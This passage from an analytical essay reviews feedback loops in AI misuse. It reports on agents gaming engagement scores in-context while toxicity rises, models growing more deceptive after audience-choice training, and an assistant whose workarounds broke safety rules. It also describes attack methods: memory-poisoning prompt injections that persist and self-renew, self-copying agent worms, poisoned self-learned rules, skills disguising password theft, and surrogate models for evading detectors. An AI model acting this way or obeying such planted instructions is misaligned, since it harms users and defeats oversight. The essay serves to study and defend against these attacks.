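| What they tested | 15 false stories that Pravda had published | 13 prompts: five adapted from NewsGuard, five on other obscure claims, three on widely debunked claims |
| Answers that repeated a falsehood | 33.5% | 5% |

Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers by entering their prompts repeatedly from Manchester and Bern. They complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or scoring rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and confused repeating a claim with flagging it as disinformation. However, The Decoder reports separate NewsGuard figures for answers that debunked the claim (48.2 per cent) and inconclusive answers (18.2 per cent). The disagreement may therefore be about how NewsGuard sorted individual answers, which outsiders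 can't check without the scoring rules.

Most of the gap between the two audits must come from the choice of chatbots, the wording of the prompts and the scoring, but we can't tell how much each contributed. The easier prompts, which covered the three widely debunked claims, explain little of it. They account for 96 of the 416 answers, and even if all 21 false answers came from the other 320, the rate for the harder prompts would be below 7 per cent.

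Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In their audit, 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, 14 in response to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 in response to the researchers' own prompts about obscure claims. A NewsGuard question about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social produced no Pravda links, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and most of the others warned that the claims were unverified or tied them to disinformation outlets.

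Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have made Pravda links appear for all kinds of prompts. That isn't a clean test, because a deliberate campaign would also have most effect on subjects nobody else had written about. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting these "data voids". Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that Pravda is doing it, since the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. Their finding is therefore better evidence of where the network has an effect than of whether anyone intended it.

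The audit also provides little evidence about training data. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page by searching, while a falsehood learned in training would come without a link. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Pravda pages found by searching therefore don't seem to explain most of the falsehoods. Gemini could have learned them in training, found them on other sites or guessed.

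*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked at the training route more directly. It examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data, and found content from Pravda and another propaganda operation, Glassbridge. It also found further signs that language models had taken in this content. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the Pravda network is meant to influence chatbots' answers. A page in the archive could have reached a model, but developers filter such archives before training. Measuring the effect on answers would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the Pravda pages and one without.

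Whether any of this forms a loop depends on what people do with the chatbots' answers. An article in Lawfare argues that once a story has spread across enough fringe outlets, AI systems that summarise it reinforce it. But answers that debunk the story can also spread, including to places that may have had no correction before. Even by NewsGuard's count, chatbots debunked Pravda's claims about three times for every two times they repeated them, so corrections would outnumber repetitions if people republished the answers at random. The loop would favour Pravda only if people were more likely to republish the false answers, or if later systems gave those answers more weight.

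## Poisoned memory in AI agents

A false web page affects an AI search tool only while searches keep finding it. An agent with persistent memory can read the page once, save a note of what it says, and rely on that note after the page is gone. The note changes only the text that the agent's software gives the model at the start of each task, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

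The cycle has four steps.

1. The agent reads something during a task, and its software writes a record or summary of the session to memory.
2. At the start of a later session, the software retrieves the entries that best match the new task and adds them to the user's request.
3. The model acts on the request and the retrieved entries together.
4. The software records that session too, including whatever the agent did because of the earlier entry.

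Attackers usually enter this cycle through prompt injection, placing instructions in material the model will read so that it follows them as if they came from the user. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the instruction as a preference and leak every later invoice as well.

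### Notes that last and notes that multiply

If the agent only keeps using its original note, there is no feedback loop, and deleting the note ends the attack. But suppose the agent also records after each invoice that it forwarded a copy as usual. After 12 invoices, its memory holds 13 entries that support forwarding copies, and deleting the original leaves 12. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call the original note's continued influence "persistence" and its spread to new entries "propagation".

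Extra copies don't increase the harm in proportion to their number. If the agent already retrieves the original note and leaks every invoice, 12 more notes can't increase the number leaked. But they make the attack harder to clean up and may match tasks the original note would not. Several entries that agree can also make the instruction look like an established practice.

### An attack that renews itself

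*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks designed to survive in two kinds of memory. The agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash and could search the web, read pages and run commands.

One kind of memory was a sliding window, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. Ordinary injected instructions disappeared once enough new text had arrived. The researchers' version also told the agent to revisit the attacker's page during every later task, and each visit put the instructions back into the window. After the agent had encountered the page in three rounds, the instructions stayed in memory through all 20 rounds of unrelated tasks.

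This closed-loop test meets the renewal condition because the agent's own action brings the instructions back. It doesn't show growth, since each visit only replaces the instructions the window is about to drop, so the loop gain is 1. The loop also depends on the attacker's website, so taking the page down should break it.

The other kind of memory was a database from which the agent retrieved relevant entries. The attack left about 240 malicious copies there, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. But the agent had first gone through 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead it to the page. That is about 0.8 copies per round, so repeated exposure to the page could account for all of them without any copy producing another.

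The copies made up about 8 per cent of a database of 3,000 entries but filled about 23 of the top 50 places in the search results. The attacker had surrounded the instructions with sentences on many common subjects so that the copies would match unrelated requests.

### One poisoned result, followed for up to 60 sessions

*MemoryDojo* is a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for comparing memory designs. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues added a malicious instruction to one result the agent received in its first session, then let it continue with ordinary tasks. The instruction was to do something the user had not requested, such as transfer $10 or recommend a particular hotel. The table gives results for 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions with GPT-5.6-Luna.

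| Memory design | Runs that stored the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful action | Retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 38% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 18% |

Four designs stored the poison almost every time, but agents that retrieved it acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0. The storage figures may also overstate the problem, because the language model that judged whether an entry contained the poison counted fragments that kept only part of the meaning.

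The last column is the best evidence here that poisoned entries multiply in memory. The researchers left retrieved entries out of the record of each new session, so the software couldn't directly copy an old note into a new one. A later copy had to come from what the agent said or did, or from the memory system rewriting its own entries. If an operator had deleted only the original entries at the end, between 18 and 40 per cent of these retrievals would still have had a poisoned source.

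The researchers also had another model reword the poison to suit each memory design. Agents then took the harmful action in 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks, and 37 to 63 per cent of retrievals included a later copy of the poison. With A-MEM and Letta, the reworded poison caused the harmful action more often in later tasks (44 and 46 per cent) than in the session when the agent first read it (19 and 26 per cent). A security test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the harm.

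Copying didn't usually make the attack grow. In runs of up to 60 sessions that mixed the four kinds of task, harmful actions became rarer over time in four designs, as expected if the loop gain was below 1. With Letta, harmful actions stayed at about 15 per cent of tasks. Letta shows the model one part of its memory in every session, so an instruction that gets into that part can last without being copied.

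The poison had less effect when the agent's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. With that history, the agent took a harmful action in 5 per cent of later tasks when it used A-MEM or Memora, in fewer with Mem0 or Graphiti, and in none with Letta. An assistant that someone has used for a long time may therefore be harder to poison than a new one. But in 45 per cent of runs, the agent with Memora still took the harmful action at least once, and a single unauthorised bank transfer may be enough for an attacker.

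### Why memory designs differ

The first difference is how much of the original wording reaches memory. A-MEM writes a note on each whole session, which can keep much of the text, while Mem0 has a language model extract separate facts and sometimes leaves out the poison. *Zombie Agents* found a larger effect. Its attack succeeded about 77 per cent of the time when memory kept the raw history, about 12 per cent when the agent wrote reflections on it, and between 3 and 15 per cent when the agent condensed its experience into reusable advice. Yang, He and colleagues say that rewriting is not a valid defence, because the agent can still turn a malicious action into a permanent rule. They are right that 15 per cent is too high for an agent that can run commands, but rewriting still stopped most of the attacks.

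Memory systems also differ in what they return. Graphiti stores whole sessions but answers a search with short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking run, its memory contained the exact instruction, but the search results left it out. Memora, by contrast, follows links from a harmless fact to the session it came from, so it can return a poisoned session that the search itself did not find.

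The effect of poisoned memory also depends on the model. With the same reworded poison and Letta's memory, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the poison in every later task but acted on it in 15 per cent. An agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna retrieved it in 72 per cent of tasks and acted on it in 46 per cent. We therefore can't rank memory designs by safety without saying which model uses them.

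### Good experiences that teach a bad rule

Some agents review their past sessions and write general rules for themselves. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can corrupt this process without giving the agent any malicious instruction. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits ten cases, each with a problem, a solution that works in that setting, and a warning about what would happen otherwise.

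In one example, the cases describe trips that ended in disaster, one in a hurricane and another in a blizzard, because an agent booked them without checking the weather. From these cases, the agent concluded that it must check the forecast before arranging any travel. When a user later needed a flight to a business meeting, it took an extra step to check the weather, even though the meeting was indoors and the user had to attend. In a medical test, the agent learned to prefer the diagnosis with the worst consequences, so it chose dengue fever for a patient whose symptoms pointed to chikungunya, a related but usually less dangerous disease.

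The table gives results for agents running on GPT-4o, an older model.

| | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent learned the intended rule | 77% | 68% | 85% |
| Agent applied the rule in later tasks | 59% | 52% | 72% |
| Agent applied it when the cases had no warnings | 15% | 10% | 18% |

One agent's accuracy in mathematics fell from 91 to 40 per cent. In the tool-use test, the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.9, which wastes the operator's money. The attack also worked on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, lowering its accuracy in mathematics from 99 to 29 per cent.

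As the last row shows, correct solutions alone had little effect, and most of the effect came from the invented disasters. So it is only partly true that the agent learned from correct experiences. A reviewer who checked whether the warnings were proportionate might catch cases that a check for wrong answers or malicious instructions would miss.

Wang and colleagues describe the strength of such a rule with an equation much like the one for loop gain:

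p(t+1) = (1 − δ)·p(t) + μ·S − ν·F(t)

Here p is the rule's priority in memory and δ is the share of it that fades in each step. S measures how useful and reliable the rule seems to the agent, F is corrective feedback from later failures, and μ and ν set how much each counts. If S and F stay constant, the priority settles at (μS − νF)/δ, so the rule lasts if its apparent support (μS) outweighs the correction (νF). The researchers offer this as a way to think about the attack and did not fit it to data.

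By this reasoning, the weather rule may be harder to remove than the medical one. A wrong diagnosis can prompt a correction, but an unnecessary forecast doesn't make a booking fail. If the agent recorded each successful trip as support for the rule, S would rise and the loop would reinforce itself. The study didn't test whether the attack grows stronger in this way, but it found that the attack remained effective after 50 further queries.

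The attack had little effect when most of the cases that the agent reviewed together were ordinary, and it worked best when all of them came from the attacker. It also depends on the agent using one memory for everyone. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would mostly be corrupting their own assistant.

### What the survey of self-evolving agents tested

Some agents save new skills, which are reusable files of instructions or program code. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared two such agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, in 40 attack scenarios, running each three times. In Hermes, a background process regularly turns recent conversations into skills, and by default these skills don't go through the security scanner. All 40 attacks left a lasting skill through this process.

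Hermes does scan skills that a user installs, but the survey reports that the scanner stopped only 1 of the 40 attacks made this way. The survey's conclusion instead gives five of eight, without explanation. OpenClaw held all 40 for a person to approve. The survey counts this as a block rate of 100 per cent, which assumes that users would refuse every one. The researchers did not test whether people would approve a harmful skill that looked useful, and at least one skill that Hermes produced disguised the theft of a password token as a routine check.

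Most of these experiments test a single step, whether an attack reaches permanent storage. One scenario is a positive feedback loop in which a skill writes improved versions of all the other skills, and each new version prompts another review that can create more. Lin and colleagues report that the attack succeeded in all three runs, but not how many skills accumulated or how fast.

The survey also lists seven ways self-modification might amplify an attack. The case studies fairly directly support one of these, that agents pass on what they have picked up in use, including poisoned notes and skills. The others rest mostly on argument. For instance, agents may gain dangerous abilities and never lose them, drop safety checks that slow them down, or come to behave well only during tests. In the survey's example, an agent that becomes 1 per cent less safe with each generation is 40 per cent less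 safe after 50. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every generation loses the same share of its safety and that nothing restores it, and the case studies didn't measure such a rate.

### Companies that try to get into memory

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to alter the memory of people's AI assistants for advertising. It examined links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and law. Many of the links were in buttons offering to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

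All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools advertised as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website more often. It also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may trust the comments strangers leave there.

Microsoft documented attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone received different advice as a result. It says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The researchers looked only at links in email, so their count doesn't show how common the practice is.

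A stored recommendation like this would persist without being a feedback loop. It could become one if the assistant recommended the company, the user then asked about its products, and the assistant saved those conversations as evidence of the user's interest.

### Spread from one agent to another

Agents that exchange messages or share a memory can also pass poison to one another. Whether it spreads depends on a threshold familiar from infectious disease: each affected agent must affect more than one other, on average, before somebody clears it. If an affected agent reaches k other agents a day, each of them takes up the poison with probability p, and the agent stays affected for d days, the average number is:

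R = k·p·d

Suppose each affected agent messages five others a day, and a tenth of those take up the poison. If owners clear their agents after three days, each affected agent initially passes the poison to an average of 1.5 others (R = 1.5), and the number affected grows. If they clear them after one day, R is 0.5, and ten affected agents lead to only about ten more before the outbreak ends. Growth slows as the poison spreads because more messages go to agents that already have it. If agents mix at random and can be poisoned again after clearing, an outbreak with an R of 1.5 levels off when a third of them are affected.

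Lin and colleagues describe an early demonstration, a worm called Morris II. A worm copies itself from one system to the next, and this one placed self-copying instructions in a memory that several agents shared. Agents that retrieved the instructions passed them on. Lin and colleagues also report that a more recent worm, ClawWorm, spread from agent to agent with a success rate of 64.5 per cent over 1,800 trials. That figure corresponds to p, the chance that an attempt to spread succeeds, not R, the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. If it held in ordinary use, the worm would keep spreading as long as each affected agent reached more than about 1.6 unaffected ones, on average, before its owner cleared it. The success rate doesn't measure how many other agents a typical agent contacts or how quickly owners notice.

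The *MemoryDojo* results allow a rough estimate of how quickly they would need to notice, assuming the harmful action is to send the poison to one new agent, which then reads it during a task. With A-MEM, agents took the harmful action in 21 per cent of later tasks, so R would pass 1 after about five tasks. It would take about 13 tasks with Graphiti, and about 19 with Memora when the memory was already full of ordinary conversations. The benchmark didn't test self-copying instructions, which might be longer and easier to notice than a request for a $10 transfer, so the real number of tasks could be higher.

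## Attackers who use AI to learn from their own results

An attacker can raise the chance of success, even against a target that doesn't change, by trying several versions of a message or program, keeping the ones that succeed, and making the next versions from those. A worm that copies itself unchanged has the same chance of success at every attempt.

Attackers were learning from their own results long before language models existed. Schröer and colleagues describe spammers who rework their messages whenever a campaign stops getting through. AI makes each version easier to write, and sometimes makes it easier to find out which versions work.

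### What selection can achieve

Suppose that 2 per cent of people reply to a fraudster's message, and that one rewording in ten raises the reply rate by a quarter while the rest make no difference. In each round, the fraudster tries some rewordings and keeps the message with the highest reply rate so far.

With one rewording per round, about one round in ten brings an improvement, so after ten rounds the reply rate is typically about 2.5 per cent. With ten rewordings per round, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Ten rounds then bring six or seven improvements, and the reply rate reaches about 8.5 per cent. The loop gain rises from about 1.02 to about 1.16 per round, although the recipients and their spam filters haven't changed. A real message would eventually run out of easy improvements, which is another case of saturation.

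This calculation assumes that the fraudster can tell which rewording is better. Distinguishing a reply rate of 2.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 14,000 messages per version by the usual statistical standards. If the fraudster sends only 100 of each, and all ten rewordings are no better than the original, there is still a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them gets five or more replies instead of the expected two. The fraudster would then base the next round on a rewording that did well by chance.

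Attackers also learn more slowly when results take time to arrive. If each round of messages needs a day for replies, ten rounds take ten days. In a romance scam, the victim may not send money until months into the conversation, so a fraudster who waits for payment gets only a few rounds a year. Counting replies is faster, but the message that attracts the most replies may not bring in the most money.

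Some attackers can avoid this problem by testing on a copy of the target. Schröer and colleagues describe researchers who sent queries to a malware detector made by the security company Kaspersky, built a model that imitated its answers, and used this copy to develop malware that would evade the original. Testing on the copy costs almost nothing and doesn't alert the defender. The copy is useful only while the real detector behaves like it, so the attacker benefits greatly if the target doesn't change.

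### Revising posts for engagement

A language model can run this kind of loop without retraining if software puts its earlier attempts and their results into its next prompt. *Feedback Loops With LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) simulated a Twitter bot that based new tweets on its past ones. As the bot refined its tweets, both engagement and toxicity rose. The paper calls this "in-context reward hacking", because the model raises its target score while a side effect that the score doesn't measure gets worse.

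In a second simulation, an AI assistant ran into software errors while carrying out users' tasks. It worked around them and completed more tasks, but some of its workarounds broke safety rules. Pan and colleagues found that using larger models did not solve the problem. Clearer instructions weren't a reliable solution either, because people may forget to mention a safety rule and models don't always follow the ones they get. These closed-loop tests were simulated and involved no attacker.

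In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a related test in which they did retrain the models. Two small open models each wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements and posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who gave their thoughts on each pair and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions, and in some runs also on the audience's thoughts, then tested them on new material. The table shows the runs that included the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

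| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

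False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one post about a bombing, the trained model gave the death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly less accurate but sold hardly any better, so it isn't clear that buyers wanted the false claims. Llama's social media posts became more accurate, so training on an audience's choices doesn't always make false claims more common.

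El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales from one training method with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from another. For elections, it combines one model's vote gain with the other model's disinformation figure. The social media figures come from a single case, the one with the largest effect.

Real people also compared Llama's product descriptions, and they preferred those from the trained version in 56 per cent of 925 choices. This suggests that an attacker could do some testing on a simulated audience, although the check covered only sales. The experiment stopped after one round of training, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have grown.

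Neither experiment included an attacker, so toxicity and falsehood were side effects. An honest operator would want to reduce them, for example by lowering the score of any post that contained them, but a hostile operator could reward them directly. If the aim were to drive a journalist off a platform, the loop would select for abuse in every round, whether or not it attracted attention. A propagandist might want less toxicity than Pan and colleagues' bot produced, because abusive posts get accounts banned. The loop would then have to find posts that both mislead people and get past moderators, which is harder.

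### The forecast of AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents could run this loop across whole populations. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to people's reactions. Such a swarm needs little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

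Schroeder and colleagues see Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example of how cost and slow revision limit campaigns run by hand. When the agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI agents could write a different version of a message for each community and run A/B tests, which show different versions to different people and compare the responses. They could then copy the most successful versions across thousands of accounts and repeat the process. A ranking algorithm that favours engagement would spread those posts further.

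The paper presents this as a forecast. It says that swarms "may" run millions of small tests if they receive enough signals, and calls the harms to democracy conditional. An earlier version, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), predicted that people would keep steering swarms in the near term. Some of its wording was less cautious, such as the statement that learning agents "run thousands of messaging experiments per hour", which the *Science* version changed to "could run". Schroeder also used the present tense in UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), saying that "swarms iterate" and "probe audiences with many variants". A reader of that article might reasonably think that somebody had observed this.

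Researchers have demonstrated two parts of this feedback loop: producing versions of a message and scoring them. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary hardware can write political messages in the voice of a chosen persona, and that software can evaluate them without human raters. The software scored the messages for consistency, which doesn't show whether they influence anyone. Olejnik also found that the content was more extreme when the personas had to answer opposing arguments.

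*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a complete loop. The researchers simulated a social network of 50 agents, ten of which promoted a political candidate and a hashtag. They ran three simulations of 50 rounds in each of three settings.

| What the ten campaign agents had | Reshares per post by ordinary agents | Comments per post by ordinary agents |
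|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| The goal and a list of their teammates | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| The goal, the list, and a joint review of results every five rounds | 1.19 | 0.33 |

This is a closed-loop test with an attacker, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning. Agents in all three settings could see how their earlier posts had done, and the joint review added both planning and engagement figures. About three fifths of the gain came from just knowing who the teammates were. The reshare figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the posts improved from one review to the next.

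### What would limit a swarm

A swarm could write a million messages far more easily than it could find enough people to test them on. Comparing two messages with response rates of 2 and 2.5 per cent takes about 28,000 views by the earlier calculation, so a million such tests would take 28 billion. The views would also have to come from the intended audience. If most came from a small group of committed supporters, as may have happened in 2016, the swarm would mainly learn what those supporters like.

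Engagement is also a poor measure of persuasion. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, reshares per post rose by 59 per cent between the first setting and the third, but the audience became no more diverse. The hashtag did spread fastest among politically opposed agents in the third setting, which is some evidence of wider reach, though the researchers caution that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with the campaign.

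Schroeder and colleagues accept part of this objection, since their earlier version says that swarms can't improve without measurable feedback. An attacker could also look for large differences, which take far fewer views to detect. Telling a 4 per cent response rate from a 2 per cent one takes only about 1,100 views per version. Schroeder and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which language models changed people's deeply held beliefs. If that carried over to conversations with anonymous accounts, a swarm might persuade people even if it learned little from its A/B tests. But the persuasion would then come from the model's existing ability, and the feedback loop would add less.

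Learning together may also make agents easier to detect. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to evade detection by varying what they write. In the simulation, however, the campaign agents' posts were already much more alike than ordinary agents' posts, and they became slightly more alike when the agents coordinated. Their similarity reached 0.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary agents, on a scale where 1 means identical. An attacker could instruct the agents to vary their posts, but might then have to give up some of the versions that worked best.

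In October 2026 Schroeder and Kunst, the lead authors of the *Science* paper, published a follow-up with other researchers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They divide AI-supported campaigns into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
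2. Many synthetic personas post coordinated content, mostly under human direction.
3. Agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

Automated learning from results begins at the third level. At the first two, a person has to read the results and decide what to change. Schroeder and colleagues call the fourth level speculative. They expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and established accounts while AI supplies volume and variety.

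### What threat reports show

AI companies' reports on the attackers they catch give some idea of which level real campaigns have reached. To show that an attacker's system learned, and not just that the attacker used AI, a report would have to describe software recording results and using them to choose or change the next attempt.

Much of the evidence on influence operations concerns AI-generated material and office work. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six tweets from OpenAI's February 2026 report. Each tweet came from a different X account, and the text matched a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts for invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. They also asked it for code to automate logins and manage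 interactions on several platforms, and used it to polish their work reports.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations. These reports may be the most revealing detail, because whoever wrote them was presumably tracking the work for somebody, and a feedback loop run by people would need such records. The requests don't show whether anyone used the reports to change the next round of posts.

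Fraud should suit this kind of learning better than propaganda does, because a payment clearly shows that a scam worked. But the romance scams and fake legal services that Help Net Security describes add AI to long-standing tactics. Schröer and colleagues mention an FBI warning about phishing messages that AI personalises for each target. Personalising a message requires information about the target, but not about the results of earlier messages.

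Malware offers clearer examples of revision. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that people in Russian-language groups tried to use OpenAI's models to refine programs that steal passwords or control computers remotely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware in active operations that itself uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Joyce, the Google vice-president responsible for the group, writes more cautiously in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers are "experimenting" with such malware. A program that rewrites itself every hour produces variants, but it learns only if it uses information about which ones escaped detection to build the next ones.

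By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the company had found its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed. Both findings show that AI helps attackers produce more, which makes variants easier to create, but neither shows what attackers do with the results of their attacks.

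Anthropic has made the strongest claim about autonomy. In November 2025 it reported a cyber-espionage campaign that its models had carried out "without substantial human intervention", and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't establish that the attack was less autonomous than the company claimed. But an agent can act autonomously without learning from past attacks. When it tries a second way in after the first fails, it is using feedback within one attack. To improve from one victim to the next, it would also have to keep a record of its results and use it in later attacks.

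None of these cases shows an attacker's system automatically learning across attempts, but the companies might not see it if it happened. OpenAI sees requests to its own models, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models for different parts of their work. One company might therefore see a request to reword a message while the reply rates are kept in a spreadsheet or sent to another company's model. Google's May report draws on Gemini, its own research and investigations by its security firm Mandiant, so it covers some victims as well as some attackers. A company can't monitor requests to an open model that an attacker runs on their own computer, and Olejnik's experiment suggests that such models are good enough to write the messages.

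The companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That number depends on what the company's investigators looked for and found. Careless operators, such as those who ask a chatbot to polish their work reports, are probably easier to catch than a program that quietly tests messages and keeps the ones that work.

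## How beneficial regulation and adaptation differ, and how attackers corrupt them

Defenders learn from results too. An email provider retrains its spam filter on last week's spam, and a government changes a rule after an accident. Most of these feedback loops do good, but anyone who can influence what a defender learns from may be able to turn the defence against the people it protects.

### Correcting an error and changing the rule

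Regulation means correcting a deviation from a target, as a thermostat does. Adaptation means changing the rule for responding after it has led to errors. A shop regulates if it moves a product down the rankings whenever customers return more than 5 per cent of the units sold. It adapts if it starts counting complaints about overheating as well, because faulty chargers keep reaching the first page.

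The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew a similar line in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He defines feedback as controlling a system by putting the results of its past performance back into it. When the results are used only as numbers to correct the system, this is the simple feedback of control engineers. When they can "change the general method and pattern of performance", he is willing to call the process learning. *Wiener on control versus learning* (2010), a blog post that reproduces the passage, describes this distinction as strange. It is hard to apply to software, where changing the method also means changing numbers.

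In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that made the distinction easier to see because it used both kinds of feedback. It had four connected units, each with a needle. The units corrected small disturbances through their existing connections. If a needle went outside set limits, a switch changed that unit's connections at random until the whole machine was stable again. The machine could therefore cope with damage its designer hadn't planned for. But it responded only to the position of the needles, so somebody who held one outside its limits could make an undamaged machine rewire itself.

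If attackers fool a system that only regulates, its wrong corrections stop once its measurements are accurate again. A system that adapts can learn a wrong rule from the false measurements and may keep it long afterwards.

### Public governance as a feedback loop

According to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the field holds that societies, like organisms and brains, regulate themselves through feedback of information. Public governance fits this description when people report incidents, officials revise rules in response, and somebody checks whether the revisions worked.

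Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out such a cycle for AI:

1. Identify and assess the risks, using incident reports among other evidence.
2. Find possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure their effects.

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. For instance, a company that expects AI-written phishing emails can limit which staff may open its most sensitive files. They compare adaptation to road safety in the United Kingdom, where speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. Measurements of the results then feed into the next assessment of risks.

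They also explain why the cycle may fail. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI's role in a harm is often harder to trace than that of cigarettes. Some harm may also become permanent before the cycle has run once. They give the example of a sudden labour market disruption that leads to political instability, which would be harder to repair than the early job losses.

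Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, worry mainly about delay. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law won approval in March 2024. Halfway through, foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) became important, and legislators had to add provisions for them. Reuel and Undheim point out that legislators could do this only because they were still negotiating. They want laws with scheduled revisions, compulsory registers of AI incidents, and permanent committees inside government that consult outside experts.

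One of their complaints is about how the Act measures risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend this threshold, contrary to their objection that the law has no provision for updating it. Their stronger objection is that a developer could avoid the rule by splitting one model into several, each trained to just below the threshold. A regulator who watched only the threshold would then see fewer risky models, even though the risk had stayed the same.

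Reuel and Undheim accept that faster revision has drawbacks. It leaves less time for analysis, and companies can't plan if the rules keep changing. It may also give industry more chances to shape the rules in its own interest, which economists call regulatory capture. A captured regulator may still collect reports and revise rules on schedule, but it pursues a different target. Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether a government running such a cycle would reduce harm from AI.

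### Five questions for telling loops apart

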